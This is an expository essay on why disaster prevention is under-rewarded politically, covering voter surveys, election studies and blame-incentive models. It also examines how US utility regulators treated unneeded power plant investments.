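Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. Among people who received no extra information, the median share for preparedness was 48% and the average was about $44.4 million. People who first read that, according to experts, better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5.3 million more on average. This increase was modest given the size of the claimed savings, and it was similar among Republicans and Democrats. Reading a description of what relief can do had no clear effect, perhaps because people already had relief in mind.

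Researchers disagree about whether 48% is high or low. Bechtel and Mannino stress that it is below half and write about opposition to preparedness. Gilens and colleagues read the same result as support, because the government spends a far smaller share on preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino report that federal authorities spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so a public that wanted roughly equal amounts would be asking for a huge change. But a near-even split is also an easy answer for someone who has never thought about the question.

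Bechtel and Mannino's other question described something closer to an unneeded precaution. A local government proposes a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. The question included the objection that the river floods only once every ten years. On average the dam would save $2 million a year, enough to repay the highest price in the study, $14 million, in seven years, ignoring interest. Average support on a scale from 1 to 10 was 6.8 when the dam cost $2 million and 6.3 when it cost $14 million. People accepted in advance that the dam would stand idle in most years, and the sevenfold difference in price changed their support surprisingly little.

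Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster did not support preparedness more than people who had not. This was true whether they measured experience by people's own accounts or by damage records for their counties. Support was higher among patient people than among less patient people.

### What legislators think voters want

If voters want prevention, politicians should be able to win votes by offering it. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) compared the views of the public with those of state legislators and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to a summary by Gilens and colleagues, people who had seen figures for their own state thought it should spend about six times as much as it did on both preparedness and relief.

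Multiplying spending on both prevention and relief by six would leave the balance between them unchanged, so this is evidence that people want more prevention, but not that they want it instead of relief. It is weaker evidence than the 69% in the survey by Gilens and colleagues, though it still contradicts the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention.

The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, explains that legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. Legislators also reported being less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

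The legislators have misjudged public opinion, though they may be right about how people vote. A politician who has seen relief spending win votes and spending on levees win none could reasonably conclude that relief is what people care about. The mistake reinforces itself, because officials who expect no credit for prevention have little reason to publicise it, and voters don't reward spending they haven't heard of.

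### How both findings can hold

Election studies measure changes in votes, while surveys include everyone with an opinion, even people who will vote for the same party whatever it does about floods. A gain of 0.77 percentage points requires fewer than one voter in 100 to switch. Most people in a county can therefore prefer prevention even if the few who switch vote for whoever sent relief payments.

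Many voters also never learn what a president has spent on flood control, whereas the researchers told people what each imaginary governor had done. Gilens and colleagues think this explains much of the gap, since the news covers a disaster and the relief that follows far more than the work done beforehand. Healy and Malhotra found no reward for larger preparedness projects, which should have been easier to notice, but they had no data on news coverage.

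Publicity may help spending on prevention win votes. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. Visible benefits do not always win votes, however. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall gain for incumbents from California's temporary bans on insurers dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire, but a modest gain in places where insurance had previously suffered little disruption.

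Voters who notice prevention work may still not know whom to credit, because a levee built under one president may first hold back a flood under another. Healy and Malhotra tried to test this by looking only at projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. Voters did not reward those either, so confusion over who built what is probably not the main reason prevention goes unrewarded. But a levee finished within one term may not face a flood until much later, so the test doesn't show whether voters would have been grateful once they saw it work.

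Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, came closer to testing that. He interviewed 810 people in 36 villages in southern Malawi, a region that floods almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. He told them whether each candidate had worked hard on a preparedness plan and, separately, whether the plan had limited the damage. On relief, he told them whether the candidate had attended coordination meetings and whether the candidate had donated money to the village.

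Effort on relief won more support than effort on preparedness, but a plan that had limited the damage won a candidate about as much support as a donation did. Hartmann concludes that people value prevention that works but doubt that effort on preparedness will achieve anything. Consistent with this, people who happened to see more candidates whose hard work had succeeded gave more credit for work on preparedness. He found no sign that the doubts came from suspicion of corruption, which is central to Gailmard and Patty's model of elections.

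These doubts may also explain why support was so strong in the American survey. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention as government spending "to prevent a future disaster", which suggests that the spending works, and almost anyone would rather avoid a flood than clean up after one. In practice, voters have to judge whether a particular levee will hold and whether the money will be spent on it at all.

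Voters do not seem to oppose spending on prevention. The election results never showed opposition, and the surveys and ballot measures suggest support. The claim that politicians gain little from prevention has better evidence behind it, at least for American presidents between 1988 and 2004, and that may matter more to a politician deciding what to fund.

### When the danger never came

None of these studies measured what voters think of prevention spending when no disaster follows, as when a county pays for a levee and the river stays low until the next election. In the surveys, people judged spending in advance or in general. Respondents knew that the imaginary governors had raised taxes for prevention, but were not told whether a disaster had followed. Hartmann's candidates had all faced a flood, and respondents were told whether the preparations had worked, which removes the uncertainty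 behind the preparedness paradox.

Healy and Malhotra's data cover the whole country over five elections, but include few counties with little or no disaster damage. Counting each county at each election separately, at least one event had caused $50,000 or more of damage in 95% of cases. They found no clear evidence that preparedness spending from the previous cycle affected the vote, or that its effect depended on how much damage followed. But in two of the four elections they could use for this test, 1996 and 2004, the other party had held the White House when the government spent the money. Voters who were grateful for the earlier work, or annoyed by it, would have had no reason to reward or punish the current president's party.

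Public concern about flood protection in New Orleans seems to have faded after Katrina. In late 2006, a year after the storm, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The drop is smaller than it looks, because the first question allowed two answers and the second only one. Residents may also have worried less because repairs had advanced. The decline doesn't show that they thought the money was wasted.

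Baron and Hershey found outcome bias in individuals, and it could make that second judgement harsher, but voters would first have to notice the levee and remember who paid for it. Voters' inattention denies politicians credit for prevention, but it may also protect them from blame when the prevention proves unnecessary. It would not protect them when everyone sees the precaution, as with an evacuation or a school closure.

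Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the American surveys, tells officials in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the project has support from both parties, they explain why they need it, and the spending is not wasteful. Officials can meet the first two conditions before building a levee, but after ten years without a flood, voters may disagree about whether the spending was wasteful.

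## How expected praise and blame change the decision to invest

An official deciding whether to pay for a levee has to guess how people would judge it after ten years without a flood, and how they would judge the decision not to build it if a flood came. If the official expects more blame for building the levee than for risking a flood, the official may not build it, even when everyone would be better off with it.

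### A good safeguard that nobody buys

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how this can happen. It is only an illustration and does not come from any published model.

A safeguard costs *c* and removes a chance *p* of a harm that would cost society *L*. Society gains from buying it if *c* is less than *pL*. The decision maker has other things to worry about. If they don't buy the safeguard and the harm comes, they suffer a punishment *D*, such as losing an election. If they do buy it, there is a probability *q* that people later call the money wasted, which hurts them by *W*. Assume for now that they mind the cost as much as if the money were their own. They buy the safeguard if

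*c* + *qW* < *pD*.

The safeguard from the first section costs 10 and removes a 5% chance of losing 400, so it is worth 20. Suppose that the punishment for harm equals the loss, so *D* is also 400, and that the decision maker expects a 90% chance of being criticized for buying the safeguard, which would hurt as much as losing 15. For them, buying it is the equivalent of losing 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5, and it spares them an expected punishment of only 20, so they turn it down even though it is worth twice its price.

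If the punishment doubles to 800, the expected punishment rises to 40, and the decision maker would buy the safeguard at any price below 26.5. They would pay 26 for something worth 20, even though they expect as much criticism for waste as before. The same public can therefore cause too little precaution or too much, depending on how harshly it punishes harm.

Other changes to the example also matter:

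| Situation | Price | Cost to the decision maker of buying | Expected gain to them from buying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 10 | 23.5 | 20 | Declines a good safeguard |
| **Punishment doubled** | 26 | 39.5 | 40 | Buys one that costs too much |
| **Punishment doubled, but a 50% chance of leaving office before any harm** | 10 | 23.5 | 20 | Declines a good safeguard |
| **Starting case, plus praise worth 100 if people see that the safeguard prevented harm** | 10 | 23.5 | 25 | Buys a good safeguard |
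| **Starting case, but the decision maker minds only a fifth of the price** | 30 | 19.5 | 20 | Buys one that costs too much |

The last row may describe many officials, since they spend other people's money.

If we ignore praise and assume that the decision maker minds the full price and stays in office, they make the right choice at every price only if *qW* equals *p*(*D* − *L*). In the example, the punishment *D* would have to be 670, which is 270 more than the real loss, to offset criticism worth only 15, because the criticism comes nine times in ten and the harm one time in 20. If the harm were ten times rarer and ten times worse, the punishment would have to exceed the loss by 2,700. No public can punish an official that heavily. A mayor can lose office only once, however many people a flood kills, so blame is least effective at encouraging precautions against the worst disasters.

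In the money experiment by Gurdal and colleagues, bad luck cost agents who chose the lottery about 2.6 times as much as needless caution cost those who chose the certain sum. At that ratio, with a 5% chance of harm without a safeguard and a 90% chance of criticism for buying one, the expected penalty for buying would be almost seven times the expected penalty for not buying. But the experiment involved only a few dollars, and a real disaster can end a career, so the true ratio of *D* to *W* is probably much higher.

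### Why reasonable voters might punish prevention

The criticism assumed in the example could arise without outcome bias. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model elections in which fully rational voters punish politicians for spending more on prevention. The policies in their model cost money immediately and bring benefits over time, and voters do not know the politicians' motives.

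A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows how the reasoning can work. Suppose 60% of politicians are honest and 40% are corrupt. An incumbent can fund a flood scheme that would be worth building even if some of the money went missing. Honest incumbents value the scheme at 3 because it would protect people, and corrupt ones value it at 6 because their friends would get the contracts. Both value another term at 10. Voters see the spending but not where the money goes, and must choose between the incumbent and an unknown challenger, who has a 60% chance of being honest.

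Suppose voters see the spending as a sign of corruption and would vote out any incumbent who funded the scheme. An honest incumbent would then give up 10 to gain 3, and a corrupt one would give up 10 to gain 6, so neither funds it. Since all incumbents behave alike, voters learn nothing about them and have no reason to prefer a challenger. If an incumbent did fund the scheme, voters might suspect corruption, because a corrupt politician has twice as much to gain. They would prefer the challenger if they put the chance that the incumbent is honest below 60%.

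Voters in this example know the scheme would be good for them. But by the time they vote, the incumbent has already spent the money, and they can only decide who will govern next. They also never find out whether their suspicion is fair, because honest politicians have stopped funding such schemes.

The rational voters in Gailmard and Patty's model behave in much the same way. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. This could explain why Americans say in surveys that they want prevention but do not reward it in elections. The punishment would also seldom show up in election records, because politicians would avoid provoking it.

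At least in the simplified version, the same voters and politicians can end up with or without flood protection, depending on what voters consider normal. If voters expected every incumbent to fund the scheme, they would learn nothing about a politician's motives from the funding, and both kinds of politician would fund it.

There is some experimental evidence that suspicion reduces support for prevention. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), players acting as citizens could contribute real money to prevent a simulated disaster. Another player, the leader, knew what prevention cost and could report a higher figure. Citizens trusted the leader less and contributed less when the rules let the leader profit from excess contributions. This shows that people notice when a leader has a reason to exaggerate the cost, but not that they see prevention spending itself as a sign of bad motives, which the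 model requires. In interviews in Malawi, Hartmann found no sign that suspicion of corruption explained people's doubts about preparedness.

In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Talbot Andrews, one of the researchers behind the experiment, suggests that governments could remedy this by committing the money to specific projects before asking voters for it. Andrews contrasts this approach with that of a small-town mayor in Oklahoma, who gave few details when asking for disaster prevention funds and was able to embezzle $4 million. In the simplified example, a binding plan would reduce a corrupt incumbent's gain from the scheme. If that gain fell from 6 to 3, spending would no longer be a sign of corruption.

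A legislature that funds an agency has a similar difficulty, because the agency knows more about the danger than the legislature does. *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation* (Forand, 2015) models an agency that can either spend its budget on solving a problem or divert the money. A larger budget prevents more disasters but wastes more money when the problem is trivial. A legislature might therefore knowingly accept some disasters, or some waste, because it cannot tell which problems are serious.

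### Warnings that will probably look wrong

Voters may trust an official's motives and still doubt the official's judgement. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, model an official who cares only about re-election and receives private information about whether the chance of a disaster is high or low. This information is always right if the official is competent and worthless otherwise. Voters want competent officials because officials make many other decisions that nobody sees. At the end of the term, voters compare what the official announced with what happened, and they re-elect the official if they have become more confident in the official's competence.

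Take the hazard from the first section, with a yearly chance of harm of either 20% or 1%, each equally likely. Assume the official faces an election after one year and voters start with even odds that the official is competent. The official learns that the chance is 20% and is sure of it. If voters take the announcement as honest, their belief that the official is competent changes as follows:

| The official announces | After no disaster (80% likely) | After a disaster (20% likely) |
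|---|---|---|
| **A high risk, which is true** | Falls to 47% | Rises to 66% |
| **A low risk, which is false** | Rises to 53% | Falls to 9% |

An honest warning has an 80% chance of damaging the official's reputation. The damage is small but enough to lose the election, because a challenger still has a 50% chance of being competent. A false reassurance would ruin the official's reputation if disaster struck, but it has an 80% chance of winning another term.

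Voters who understand this stop believing announcements, so the official's information no longer reaches them, an outcome economists call a babbling equilibrium. If voters do not understand it, they assume that the official has invested the right amount, and the official invests too little. The problem arises in both cases even without outcome bias or hindsight bias, because a quiet year is slight evidence that the warning was wrong.

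Whether an official exaggerates or understates the risk depends on whether the disaster is more likely than not. Suppose the chance of a disaster is either 60% or 90%, and the official knows it is 60%. A disaster would probably follow and make 90% look correct, so the official would exaggerate. A longer term in office can help in both cases, because voters see more years of evidence before they judge. Confidence can also help, because officials who trust their own information have more reason to expect events to prove them right.

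Benoît and Dubra apply the model to New Orleans. Most experts thought stronger levees were worth the money. But judging by the historical record, the chance of a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, was only 2.4% in four years and 4.7% in eight, so an official who left the levees alone had a more than 95% chance of getting through two terms without one. Benoît and Dubra call this a rational bet for the government, though a poor one given the damage a storm could do. The figures show that officials had an incentive to leave the levees alone, but not that anyone acted on it.

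If voters promised to re-elect officials whatever happened, officials would have no reason to mislead them. Benoît and Dubra point out that this would fail if learning about the danger took even a little effort, since officials with guaranteed jobs would have no reason to find out.

### Following opinion against better information

Officials also know what voters think before anything has happened. In a 2001 model, the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts studied when leaders "pander", meaning that they choose a popular policy despite having information that it is wrong. Shotts explains in an article by Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, that new leaders have less reason to pander because voters have time to see that an unpopular decision was right. The temptation grows as the election approaches, and it is stronger for leaders in a close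 race than for those far ahead or far behind.

Shotts later worked with Scott Ashworth on a model of how the news media affect pandering. According to Snyder (2011), voters in the model keep a leader who made the popular choice unless events prove it wrong, but keep a leader who made the unpopular choice only if events prove it right.

Suppose a leader who wants only to be re-elected is 80% sure that the unpopular choice is right, and there is a 90% chance that voters will learn the truth before the election. Under this rule, the leader has a 72% chance of re-election (0.8 × 0.9) after making the unpopular choice and a 28% chance after making the popular one. If the chance that voters learn the truth is only 50%, those chances become 40% and 60%, so the leader panders by making the popular choice.

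A leader's decision about a precaution affects what voters can learn about whether it was needed. If a leader buys an unpopular safeguard and it works perfectly, no harm follows, nobody can prove that the leader was right, and voters choose someone else. A leader who skips it loses office only if the harm occurs, so with a 5% chance of harm they keep their job 95% of the time. A leader who buys a popular safeguard keeps office unless someone proves that it was unnecessary, which is hard to do after a quiet year. Leaders will therefore tend to neglect unpopular safeguards and buy too many popular ones.

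Snyder describes how Earl Warren, the governor of California, proposed a popular safeguard that he thought was useless. In 1950, Warren faced a difficult election while the public feared Communist infiltration. He proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists, although seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university staff. His later writings show that he knew the law was likely to be ineffective. This is only one case, and politicians' later accounts of their private beliefs can be self-serving, but Warren's change of position is on record.

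Better reporting usually makes pandering less attractive, but Ashworth and Shotts found an exception. A leader may avoid a sound but unpopular policy for fear that even unbiased journalists will mistakenly criticize it. Journalists can sometimes make honest decisions easier by criticizing a leader only when the evidence is overwhelming. Similarly, auditors who criticize every safeguard that nobody ends up needing may give officials another reason not to buy one.

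Voters also choose how closely to examine policies. *Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani, 2022) extends the 2001 model by requiring voters to make an effort to find out whether a policy worked. When the effort required is moderate, they generally examine unpopular policies more closely than popular ones. This can encourage honesty, because a leader who made a sound but unpopular choice is more likely to be proved right. But it can also lead a leader with good prospects of re-election to avoid risk by choosing a policy that nobody will examine.

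### When an uncertain result should affect a reward

The voters in these models use results to decide whom to trust with the next term, while an employer sets a bonus to make people take care while they work. In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström showed that a result that depends partly on luck should affect someone's pay if it adds information about what the person did, beyond what the employer can already observe. Otherwise, including it only exposes the person to extra risk.

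Suppose a legislature cannot tell whether its officials study hazards carefully before buying safeguards. Safeguards prove necessary 5% of the time when careful officials choose them and 1% of the time when careless officials do. Careful officials are therefore five times as likely to choose a safeguard that proves necessary, but nearly as likely to choose one that proves unnecessary (95% versus 99%). By Holmström's principle, the legislature should reward officials well for a safeguard that visibly prevents harm and penalize them only slightly for one that was not needed. If it could observe everything the officials had done to study the hazard, it should ignore the result.

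A legislature would find this hard to follow because it would have to know what a safeguard had prevented, and a more effective safeguard leaves less evidence of that. If officials got no reward for safeguards that worked but still received a small penalty for each one that proved unneeded, they would have a reason to buy none.

Elections have to both motivate politicians and select good ones. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that these aims can conflict. In their model, voters see only results, which depend on a politician's effort, ability and luck. If extra effort helps less able politicians most, stronger pressure to work hard narrows the gap between their results and those of abler politicians, so voters get better results but learn less about whom to keep. If extra effort helps abler politicians most, the gap widens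 and voters learn more.

Flood protection could be an example of the first situation. If the threat of losing office made every mayor build a high wall, all the towns would stay dry, and voters could not tell which mayors were good. Voters would learn more from a flood that tests the walls. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that disasters change what voters can learn about an incumbent. Rational voters may therefore vote differently after a flood even if they don't blame anyone for the weather, so an official can reasonably expect a disaster to affect the next election.

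### When fear of blame leads to too much protection

In Baron and Hershey's cancer-test experiment, students rated a physician who ordered a test that could not change the treatment higher than one who skipped it, whether or not the woman had cancer. Such judgments give physicians a clear reason to order the test. In the simple model, *W* was negative because the students praised the physician for a needless precaution. The experiment did not measure what physicians actually do.

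Experts who give warnings can also gain by exaggerating. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) describes a problem that earlier researchers named the Forecaster's Dilemma. Forecasts get unusual attention after extreme events, such as the 2008 financial crisis, so a forecaster who always predicts calamity will seem more accurate than a skilled one. People rarely check the predicted calamities that didn't happen. In the simple model, this puts *q* close to zero. With *D* at 800, a decision maker who expects no criticism for waste would pay up to 40 for a safeguard worth 20.

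Hoga and Lehmann identify a separate reason to exaggerate. Suppose someone asks an expert for the probability that a volcano will erupt within 20 years and promises to pay for accuracy as soon as the answer is known. An eruption could settle the question early, but nobody can be sure there was no eruption until the 20 years are over. An impatient expert cares more about being right in the cases that pay early. Say the true chance is 20%, half of it early and half late, and the expert values an early payment twice as much as a late one. Under a standard scoring rule, which penalizes the square of the error, the expert does best by reporting

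(0.20 + 0.10) / (1 + 0.10) ≈ 27%.

Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of such adjustments in data from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They conclude that existing forecasts of this kind probably overstate the chance that events will happen early. Forecasters do this out of impatience rather than fear of blame, and they can instead understate the chance if something could rule the event out early. A government that relied on the 27% would still spend too much, paying up to 109 for full protection against a possible loss of 400 when that protection is worth 80.

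Officials have a reason to be too careful about evacuations. *The Politics Of Disaster* (Appel, 2011) quotes a commentator who thinks the safe course for governors and mayors is to start from the worst projections and add a margin. This is an opinion about incentives, not evidence of how officials behave, but the simple model shows why it is plausible. The storm will arrive within days, so the mayor will still be in office to take the blame for not evacuating, and residents bear much of the cost of leaving. A levee comes out of the mayor's own budget, and the flood may not come until someone else is mayor. The same mayor could therefore neglect the levee and order too many evacuations.

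However, residents notice when they leave home for a storm that misses them. If they resent it enough, the mayor could come to fear their criticism more than being blamed for staying silent, and would then wait too long to order the next evacuation.

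## How utility regulators treat investment that was not needed

American electricity regulation provides dozens of cases for testing whether fear of blame changes investment. In these cases, somebody formally decided that a precaution had been unnecessary and put a price on the mistake, and the same companies then had to decide whether to invest again. In the 1960s and early 1970s, electricity companies expected demand to keep growing fast and began building plants to avoid a shortage. Demand then grew far more slowly than forecast. The companies cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, and finished other plants whose power nobody yet needed. State regulators had to decide how much of the cost customers would pay and how much shareholders would.

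Each of these decisions has a date, a dollar amount and written reasons, and the company's spending is on record for years before and after. No comparable record exists when a voter turns against a mayor over a levee.

A surplus power plant is only partly comparable to a flood wall. Building a plant does not stop demand from growing, so anyone can check the meters later and see that the shortage never came, and the preparedness paradox hardly arises. Companies also profit from building plants because regulators let them earn a return on their investment, whereas a health ministry earns nothing on its vaccine. And regulators penalised many nuclear plants for costing far more than the original estimate, which is a complaint about how the company built the plant, whether or not the plant was needed. The record is therefore better evidence of how organisations respond to penalties than of how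 fairly people decide who deserves them.

### Who pays for a plant

In much of the United States, one company has a monopoly on supplying electricity to an area, so a state commission sets the price. It works out how much money the company may collect each year:

revenue = running costs + taxes + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base).

The rate base is the money that investors have put into plants and wires and not yet recovered. Customers repay it through depreciation charges over the life of the equipment. Suppose a company builds a plant for $100 million that should last 40 years, and the commission allows a return of 8%. In the first year, customers pay $2.5 million of depreciation and $8 million of return for the plant, on top of fuel and wages. If the commission disallows the plant, the shareholders neither recover their $100 million nor earn a return on it.

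Commissions have used three tests to decide what customers pay for. Under the prudence test, customers pay for whatever it was reasonable to spend given the information available at the time, even if the plant turns out to be useless. Under the used-and-useful test, they pay only for assets that actually serve them. Under the economic-value test, they pay no more than the plant is worth to them, which a commission can measure by what the same power would have cost from another source. The last two tests depend on how the investment turned out. Some states require a plant to pass both the prudence and used-and-useful tests, which *The Pig in the Python Revisited* (Baumol and Sidak, 2020) calls a belt-and-suspenders rule.

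The three tests give very different results when applied to the facts of *Duquesne Light Company v. Barasch*. According to a case summary by Abdel Aziz, Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh electricity company, had spent $34,697,389 on four nuclear plants by the time it and its partners cancelled them in 1980. Under the prudence test, if the decision to start was sound, Duquesne would recover the full amount, plus a return while it waits for the money. Under the used-and-useful test, it would recover nothing, since the plants never produced any power. Under the economic-value test, it would also recover nothing, except perhaps the resale value of some land or equipment.

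Pennsylvania had sometimes compromised on sound investments that produced nothing by having customers repay the money over several years without a return. If spread over ten years, the repayments would have given Duquesne about $3.47 million a year. If its investors could have earned 10% elsewhere, those payments would have been worth only about $21.3 million at the start, so the shareholders would still have borne almost 40% of the loss.

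The two ex post tests give the same answer for a cancelled plant but can give different answers for a finished one. Suppose a plant cost $1,000 million, customers need only 60% of its capacity, and over its life it will save them $700 million compared with buying power elsewhere.

| Test | Duquesne's cancelled plants: customers repay | Invented surplus plant: customers repay |
|---|---|---|
| **Prudence** (assuming the decision was sound) | $34.7 million | $1,000 million |
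| **Used-and-useful** | Nothing | $600 million |
| **Economic value** | Nothing, or the resale value | $700 million |

Baumol and Sidak object to the idea that the other 40% of such a plant is useless. Companies cannot add capacity one kilowatt at a time, so a new plant sized for the next ten years will be too big at first. Spare capacity also insures customers against a heat wave or a breakdown elsewhere, and insurance benefits people even in years when they make no claim. At least one federal appeals court has accepted a similar argument about plants still under construction, reasoning that customers already get an "assurance of adequate future service". Baumol and Sidak suspect that regulators often declare capacity useless when it is not. They use California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001 to show how a narrow reading of the test can leave customers exposed to rare events.

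But a company could call any surplus "insurance", so a regulator who accepts the principle still has to ask where the estimate of the risk came from, as with the $10 safeguard.

### A sound decision that investors paid for

Duquesne's loss became the leading American case on whether a state may judge an investment entirely by how it turned out. In 1967 Duquesne joined four other companies to build seven large nuclear units. By 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island, the companies had cancelled four of the units. Pennsylvania's commission let Duquesne recover its spending on them over ten years. David Barasch, the state's consumer advocate, objected that a 1982 law barred companies from charging customers for plants that were not "used and useful", and Pennsylvania's highest court agreed.

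The companies argued that this amounted to the state taking their property without compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), even though it described the spending as "prudent and reasonable when made". The judges considered the companies' overall earnings. The cancelled plants came to about 1.9% of Duquesne's rate base, and losing the repayments cut its yearly revenue by about 0.4%. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that this neither threatened the company's finances nor left its shareholders with too little. He also wrote that the Constitution "is not designed to arbitrate these economic niceties" (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

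The ruling allows but does not require states to use the used-and-useful test. The judges also warned that a state could raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors paid for bad investments but never gained from good ones.

They also assumed that a state which puts more risk on investors will let them earn a higher return to compensate. That is reasonable for investments made after investors know the rule. But Pennsylvania passed its law two years after the companies had cancelled the plants, so the returns they earned while spending the money can hardly have included a premium for the added risk. The companies did have some warning, because American regulators had been excluding useless property from rates since early in the twentieth century.

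### When judging by results need not reduce investment

Utilities complain that when regulators judge a plant by its results, customers get its power at cost if it turns out cheap, but shareholders absorb the excess if it turns out expensive. Lyon (1991), in *Regulation with 20-20 Hindsight*, modelled this complaint and found that such terms need not lead a company to build too little when the regulator judges a plant by the costs the company avoided by building it, as in the economic-value test.

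A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that buying a certain amount of power elsewhere would cost customers 100, and that a company could instead build a plant that will cost either 60 or 120, with equal odds. The average cost is 90, so the plant is worth building. If customers pay the plant's cost up to a limit of 100, the company breaks even half the time and loses 20 the other half, so it will refuse to build. If the commission lets it collect 80 when the plant costs 60, it gains 20 or loses 20 with equal odds, so it is willing to build. Customers then pay 80 or 100, an average of 90, which is less than the 100 they would pay elsewhere.

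In one of Lyon's models, the commission may have to raise the allowed return to keep the company's expected profits from falling below zero. If it does, judging investments by their results doesn't change how much the company invests, and it stops the company from paying too much to get rid of uncertainty about construction costs.

His other model covers companies that tend to build overly large and risky plants. Suppose a company can build a small plant for 95 or a large one that is equally likely to cost 70 or 130. If it recovers whatever it spends and earns a profit on every dollar, it will prefer the large plant, which costs 100 on average. If customers never pay more than 100, the company would lose 30 on the large plant half the time, so it builds the small one. Here, penalizing a bad result prevents a bad decision, even though a company that was simply unlucky would pay the same penalty.

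Disallowances can also lead utilities to build more. *Disallowances and overcapitalization in the U.S. electric utility industry* (2009), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, starts from the old observation that a company will invest too much if it earns more on its capital than the capital costs. The paper's model shows that disallowances can make this worse by lowering the return. As a rough example, a company that earns 2% above its cost of capital on $1 billion of plant makes $20 million. If it expects disallowances to cut that margin to 1%, it needs $2 billion of plant to make the same profit. The effect disappears if the company expects to lose money on each new plant, because it then has no reason to build any.

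Companies may also shift spending to areas the regulator reviews less closely. In a later paper, *Regulation with "20-20 Hindsight"*, Lyon (1992) considered contracts for inputs such as fuel. A long-term contract protects the company if prices rise but looks like a mistake if they fall. In the model, when a regulator that also limits profits judges these contracts by their results, the company buys more on the spot market, at the current price, and invests more in capital. Its profits fall, and customers may end up better or worse off. A different version of the review, which works more like a price cap, can lead the company to choose the contracts with the lowest expected cost.

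Lyon's higher return helps only if investors trust the regulator to pay it. Once a company has built a plant, it cannot move the plant and will keep running it for any price that covers fuel and wages. A regulator is therefore tempted to promise a fair return and then pay less. Gilbert and Newbery (1994), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, modelled this as a repeated game in which the company can respond to a broken promise by refusing to invest in future.

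Suppose that underpaying for a finished plant saves customers 100 once, but the company then refuses to build any more, which costs them 15 every year after. If the regulator discounts the future at 10% a year, those losses are worth 150 today, more than the 100 saved, so it keeps its promise to pay in full. At 20% they are worth 75, so it breaks the promise. An official facing an election is likely to discount the future at a rate closer to 20%.

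Gilbert and Newbery concluded that guaranteeing a return only on plant that is used and useful can support efficient investment in a wider range of conditions than leaving the regulator free to set prices. The rule can do this, although it looks harsher, because it doesn't promise investors a return on idle plant. A regulator is most tempted to break that promise, since customers can see no benefit from idle plant. Without it, investors can have more confidence that the regulator will keep its promise to pay for plant that is in use.

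A broken promise can also frighten companies that were not its victims. Lyon and Li (2004) modelled how a disallowance damages a regulator's reputation. In an example with invented numbers, companies think there is an 80% chance that their regulator is fair and disallows only one plant in ten, and a 20% chance that it is opportunistic and disallows six in ten. The regulator then disallows a neighbour's plant. The probability that it is opportunistic becomes

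(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

The companies' estimate of the chance of losing their own next plant rises from 20% to 40%. However, if everybody knows that the neighbour built its plant incompetently, the companies learn almost nothing, because even a fair regulator would have disallowed it. The damage therefore depends on what the other companies think the penalty was for.

### What companies did after the penalties

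Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, used this idea to work out why American regulators had imposed so many penalties. They followed 132 electric utilities from 1970 to 1991, a period in which regulators disallowed costs more than 50 times, for a total of about $19 billion. The average disallowance was somewhat under $380 million, roughly ten times what Duquesne lost.

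Three explanations were possible, and they lead to different predictions about which companies should have invested less afterwards. Regulators may have been opportunistic, taking advantage of companies that had already spent the money. In that case every utility in the state should have cut back, because any of them could be next. If regulators were punishing bad luck, such as a fall in demand, the companies exposed to the same bad luck should have cut back, especially those with half-built nuclear plants. If regulators were punishing bad management, well-run companies in the same state had no reason to cut back.

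The companies that regulators had penalised invested less afterwards. Other utilities in the same state did not cut their investment, except those that were building nuclear plants they would operate themselves.

This is hard to reconcile with general opportunism by regulators, or at least with any that other companies noticed. The exception is the nuclear builders, whose reaction is harder to interpret. They may have concluded that their regulator would make them pay for bad luck, or they may have seen the same mistakes at their own construction sites. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because only the operators reacted. Companies that merely owned a share in somebody else's nuclear plant had also sunk money into it and would also suffer if demand fell, but they were not in charge of building it. However, operators usually had more money at stake, so they had more to fear under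 either explanation.

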